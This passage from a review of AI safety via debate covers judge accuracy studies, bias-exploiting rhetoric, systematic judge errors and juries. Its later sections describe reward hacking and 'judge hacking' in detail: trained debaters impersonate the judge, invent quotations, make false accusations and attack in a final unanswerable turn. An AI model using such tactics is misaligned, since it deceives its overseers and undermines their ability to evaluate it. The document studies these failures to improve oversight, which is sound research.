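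Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who had a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, well below 50%. The researchers report no direct test of whether final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy. Their percentages imply that 53 of 92 people answered correctly after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy. If the two methods were equally good, a gap in final accuracy at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

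One way to deal with the unequal start is to look separately at people who began with the right answer and those who began with the wrong one. The following percentages are calculated from the published results.

| Study | Change of mind | Debate | Consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | Right answers abandoned | 15% | 31% |
| | Wrong answers corrected | 45% | 46% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Right answers abandoned | 11% | 44% |
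| | Wrong answers corrected | 35% | 41% |

In both studies, far fewer people gave up a right answer after a debate than after a consultancy, but people who started out wrong were no more likely to correct themselves. In a debate, one debater always defends the judge's initial answer, whereas a consultant may attack it unopposed. When consultants in Rahman and colleagues' study argued for a wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, about half of the judges changed their minds. The 2026 percentages are based on small numbers (judges abandoned 4 of 38 right answers with debate and 18 of 41 with consultancy), but the pattern is the same in both studies.

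Another 89 people in the 2026 study read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers still take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

### Confidence, voting and discussion

If judges know when they are likely to be wrong, people can act on the confident verdicts and set the rest aside. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. In Khan and colleagues' study, the same cut-off kept 65% of the judgments, and 94% of those were correct. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they were at least 95% sure, as they were right only 88%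 of the time.

Rising confidence does not show that a method works. In the 2026 study, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with consultancy, where accuracy did not improve, and from 58 to 68 with debate, where it did.

The same researchers tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges reached 61.3% after a debate, so voting added between one and four points. The gains of nearly 20 points from before to after the debate overstate the benefit of voting, because a majority vote magnifies whichever way the individuals already lean, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts.

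Discussing a debate after reading it did not measurably improve people's accuracy. When small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by about five points. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

### Weaker AI judges

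Debate did not reliably help the AI judges in the 2026 study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because of a bias toward whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side opened and 27.3% when the other side did.

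The contrast between AI judges and people is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers from training, so they had little to gain. The researchers created judges that started out wrong by instructing models to hold a false belief, so a model that refused to change its answer may only have been following instructions. AI judges can benefit a lot when they lack the information. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of AI judges that couldn't see the story from 48% to 76%.

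Panels of AI judges tended to conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Seven-member panels that mixed models and personas improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the researchers varied the models and personas together, so it isn't clear which helped.

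### How well did the debaters lie?

None of these studies fully met Irving and Askell's demand for skilled liars. Parrish and colleagues paid their writers a $0.50 bonus when a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, and $0.10 for a right one. But those writers got feedback on whole batches of arguments and never faced an opponent. Michael and colleagues came closer, with experienced debaters who competed on a leaderboard for months. They still warn that their liars may have missed better strategies, which is hard to check because an analyst would have to think of the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

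The AI debaters had less practice at fooling people, and none had trained against human judges. Khan and colleagues selected the best of 16 drafts, a much weaker search than training a model to win. They also note that their models had already been trained in ways that favour honesty. The 2025 and 2026 studies only instructed ordinary models to argue for a side.

The 2026 study also restricted what its dishonest debaters could say. Each had to defend a fixed false statement and stay consistent with a broader falsehood, such as the claim that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A debater free to choose its own lie could have admitted that Concorde flew and misled the judge about something smaller.

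## Can debaters exploit a judge's errors, and what would prevent it?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote persuasive tricks into the debates instead of relying on debaters to find good ways of misleading the judge, and measured how far the tricks moved the verdict.

### Rhetorical tricks

The debates concerned four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, whom the researchers chose because many readers of the story had suspected that person. The debaters described the case, made their accusations and rebutted each other, under instructions not to invent evidence. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

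- anchoring, or giving too much weight to whatever one hears first
- verbosity bias, or taking a longer argument for a better one
- overlooking fallacies, such as straw men and false dilemmas
- trusting jargon because it sounds expert

The tricks helped the correct side in half of the rewritten debates and the wrong side in the other half. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would have chosen that side. The estimates for single tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, so it is unclear which tricks work. The verbosity estimate is also hard to interpret because the longer arguments contained an extra reason, and a judge who gives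 weight to an extra reason isn't necessarily biased.

The experiment also left out debate's main defence against rhetoric, an opponent who can respond. Liu and colleagues kept the other side's turns exactly as they were in the original debate, so nobody could tell the judge that an argument was a straw man. There is slight evidence that such a warning would have helped. The 88 people who could say afterwards which side had used a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered after giving their verdict, and people who have already rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased.

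The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the side with the tricks and moved none the other way. The 8.6-point figure therefore probably overstates what jargon or padding does in a typical argument. But a debater in training would also keep whatever works, and would make far more attempts, so the figure could understate what a trained debater can do.

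Speaking order may matter more than any of the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two stories in which the honest side spoke first may just have been easier.

Honest debaters can use tricks like these too. If both sides learned them, the effects might cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. Errors that help only the wrong answer are a more serious problem. Confirmation bias is one such error when the judge already believes something false.

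### Looking for evidence and finding agreement

Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking online. Their final answers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

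The checking helped somewhat, because people's confidence in GPT-4 grew less when it was wrong than when it was right, though it grew in both cases. Many participants treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation, and one explained a wrong answer with "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

In a debate, the opponent is supposed to supply that reasoning, so these results may not carry over. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns. In a smaller preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could chat with it and 73% for those who also read one argument for each answer.

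### Why rare errors can be fatal

A judge who makes few mistakes may still be easy to exploit, because debaters influence which questions the judge answers. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states the problem mathematically. A debate about a large question narrows to a small one that a person can answer directly. Irving models the person as a function *H* that takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness.

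Random mistakes are easy to reduce by majority vote. If a judge has a 90% chance of being right on each independent attempt, the majority of three attempts is right about 97% of the time. Majority voting doesn't remove a systematic error, because the judge gives the same wrong answer every time.

Suppose people are systematically wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions, and nobody knows which ones. If *ε* is 1% and there are a million equally common questions, people are wrong on up to 10,000 of them. A researcher who tests a judge on 200 ordinary questions will see about two mistakes and conclude that the judge is excellent.

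A dishonest debater may be able to steer the dispute to a question the judge gets wrong. If the judge is right on 99% of questions, the errors are independent, and the debater can choose among 100 questions, the chance that the judge is wrong on at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 questions, it is more than 99%. A debater who can always find such a question will beat the judge, even though the judge is right on 99% of ordinary questions.

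The value of *ε* therefore depends on *μ*, Irving's name for the distribution of questions over which researchers measure it. This distribution could cover the questions people normally meet or the questions that trained debaters bring them, and people who are very accurate on the normal questions can still do very badly on the debaters' questions.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving proposes a rule that would require a debater to show that an argument holds despite errors of this size. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it.

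1. Bob marks a set of questions that make up no more than a fraction *ε* of *μ*.
2. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.
3. If it reaches an unmarked question, the judge's answer stands.

If Alice's case rests on a judgment about a single question, Bob can mark that question and win. Alice needs an argument that would hold up whichever questions people get wrong. According to Irving's post, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

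Bob's list of marked questions would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, as in cross-examination, and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. Researchers could also test the copy on questions drawn from *μ* to check that it doesn't reject too many. But Bob would still have to work out much of the strategy before the debate starts.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish *ε* when many of the questions that matter have no known answers. Irving replied that researchers could sometimes get better answers by paying for larger teams with more expertise and time, then count how often ordinary judges disagree with those answers. He also suggested raising *ε* until debate stops producing useful work, then lowering it a little. The first method helps only with errors that experts don't share. The second gives the largest margin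 for error at which debate is still useful, which may be smaller than the margin developers need.

Another objection in the same discussion seems harder to answer. In the example above, Bob may mark 10,000 questions. If only 200 questions bear on Alice's claim, Bob can mark all of them, and no argument for the claim can survive, even if the claim is true. Researchers could avoid this by measuring *ε* only over the questions that come up in debates about that claim, which would leave Bob two to mark. But the rule would then rely on people being right about 99% of the questions that trained debaters steer them toward, and that is what's in doubt. Irving calls the protocol "misleading as stated" because it doesn't specify *μ*.

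### What debaters learn when they train to win

Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, described debaters steering arguments toward the judge's "cognitive blind spots". A theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues, summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

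The most direct evidence comes from experiments with AI judges, which can give the huge number of verdicts that training requires. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the simplest version, the model in training, "Alice", wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

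Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, while rewards kept rising. Alice began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant, and about 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, "Bob", whose reward was the share of votes against Alice. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained Alice on the correct answers. The two-point gain from adding a critic is small. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because when the answers aren't known, nobody can tell when to stop training.

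This worked only because Bob had a limit of 50 to 150 words. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques grew steadily longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restricts them. They also note that a word limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. OpenAI's team faced a similar trade-off with human debaters, whose short arguments left room for ambiguity.

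Telling Bob, the critic, to be honest made no difference by the end of training. One prompt told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told Bob to present the strongest case against Alice. Under both, Bob attacked real gaps in the reasoning and quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the researchers instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, the critic improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from.

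When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and Alice's solutions more accurate, although Alice also started using capital letters and making accusations. This is some evidence that opponents could have protected the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

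Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the judge got worse as debate training went on. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, it first agreed with a solution, then denounced it in the last turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solutions became more accurate. If developers use the trained model's answers and discard the debates, a dishonest critic may do less damage than a dishonest solver.

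Both experiments used mathematics, where errors are usually definite enough for a critic to point to. Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to be worse at telling sound reasoning from persuasion on subjective questions.

### Would a jury help?

As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge the same debate. Condorcet's theorem shows when this should work. If each of three jurors is right with probability *p*, independently, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The table gives the result for different juries. The last two columns return to the example of a million questions, of which each juror gets about 1% wrong.

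| Jurors | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time | Questions the majority gets wrong, if blind spots are independent | Questions the majority gets wrong, if blind spots are identical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 298 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 71.0% | 29.0% | Fewer than 1 | 10,000 |

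Juries look much better against judge hacking than the first column suggests. Seven jurors raise accuracy from 60% to only 71%, but if their blind spots are independent, a debater has almost no questions to steer toward that the jury would get wrong. If their blind spots are identical, the benefit disappears. People's blind spots presumably overlap in part. If a tenth of each juror's blind spot is common to everyone, there are at least 1,000 questions that every juror gets wrong, however large the jury.

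AI judges share many of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten panels, each of three language models, on deciding whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%. The paper gives the variance of a panel's error as

*e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*,

where *K* is the number of judges, *e* is how often each one errs and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and no panel of any size can do better than two. Choosing judges who make different mistakes would help, but that requires knowing which questions each one gets wrong.

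Rhetoric could make jurors' errors worse because they all read the same argument. Suppose a trick raises each juror's chance of choosing the wrong side from 50% to 58.6%, as in Liu and colleagues' pooled estimate. If the seven jurors otherwise vote independently, the majority will choose the wrong side 68% of the time, an increase of 18 points compared with 8.6 for each juror.

There is little evidence about real juries. The 2026 study of human judges found a small gain from voting, but its debaters had not trained to exploit anyone. Another option is to change how each person judges. Liu and colleagues cite research on courtroom judges and suggest checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide. In their study, people whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Focusing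 on physical evidence may improve judgment, or better judges may be more likely to do it anyway. Giving a checklist to randomly chosen judges could test which explanation is right.

### Studying the supervisors

The *Cognitive Science* agenda from UK AISI approaches systematic human error by designing a process around fallible people. Besides pooling and discussion, it asks whether giving people more time improves their judgments enough to justify collecting fewer of them, which questions people should put to a stronger model, and whether they ignore an AI assistant's help or follow it uncritically. It also proposes finding signs of trustworthiness that a layperson can recognise, such as an expert's tone or confidence. That seems risky in debate, because a debater trained against the judge can learn to imitate whatever tone the judge trusts.

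The agenda also includes more debates between people. Researchers have not yet shown in a controlled experiment that cross-examination helps, and Michael and colleagues' debates did not use it. No one has tried prover-estimator debate, the proposed answer to obfuscated arguments, with human participants. In a third experiment, researchers would make small changes to a debate and see whether the outcome changes drastically, since the theory behind these methods assumes that it doesn't. Liu and colleagues found that mostly stylistic changes altered some verdicts, which is a reason to test this assumption.

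In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how developers build frontier AI. They point out that psychologists have studied anchoring and similar distortions for decades, but researchers have rarely applied this work to how people evaluate open-ended text.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, name five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgments are biased and shift with context, people disagree about values, their attention is limited, they have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise, and they struggle to check work that requires expertise they lack. Debate is mainly a response to the last bottleneck, though its short transcripts also save attention. Judge hacking exploits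 biased judgment. Disagreement about values is a different problem for juries, because jurors may split without any of them making a mistake. A majority vote then shows which values are more common on the jury, and adding jurors won't bring it closer to a correct answer.
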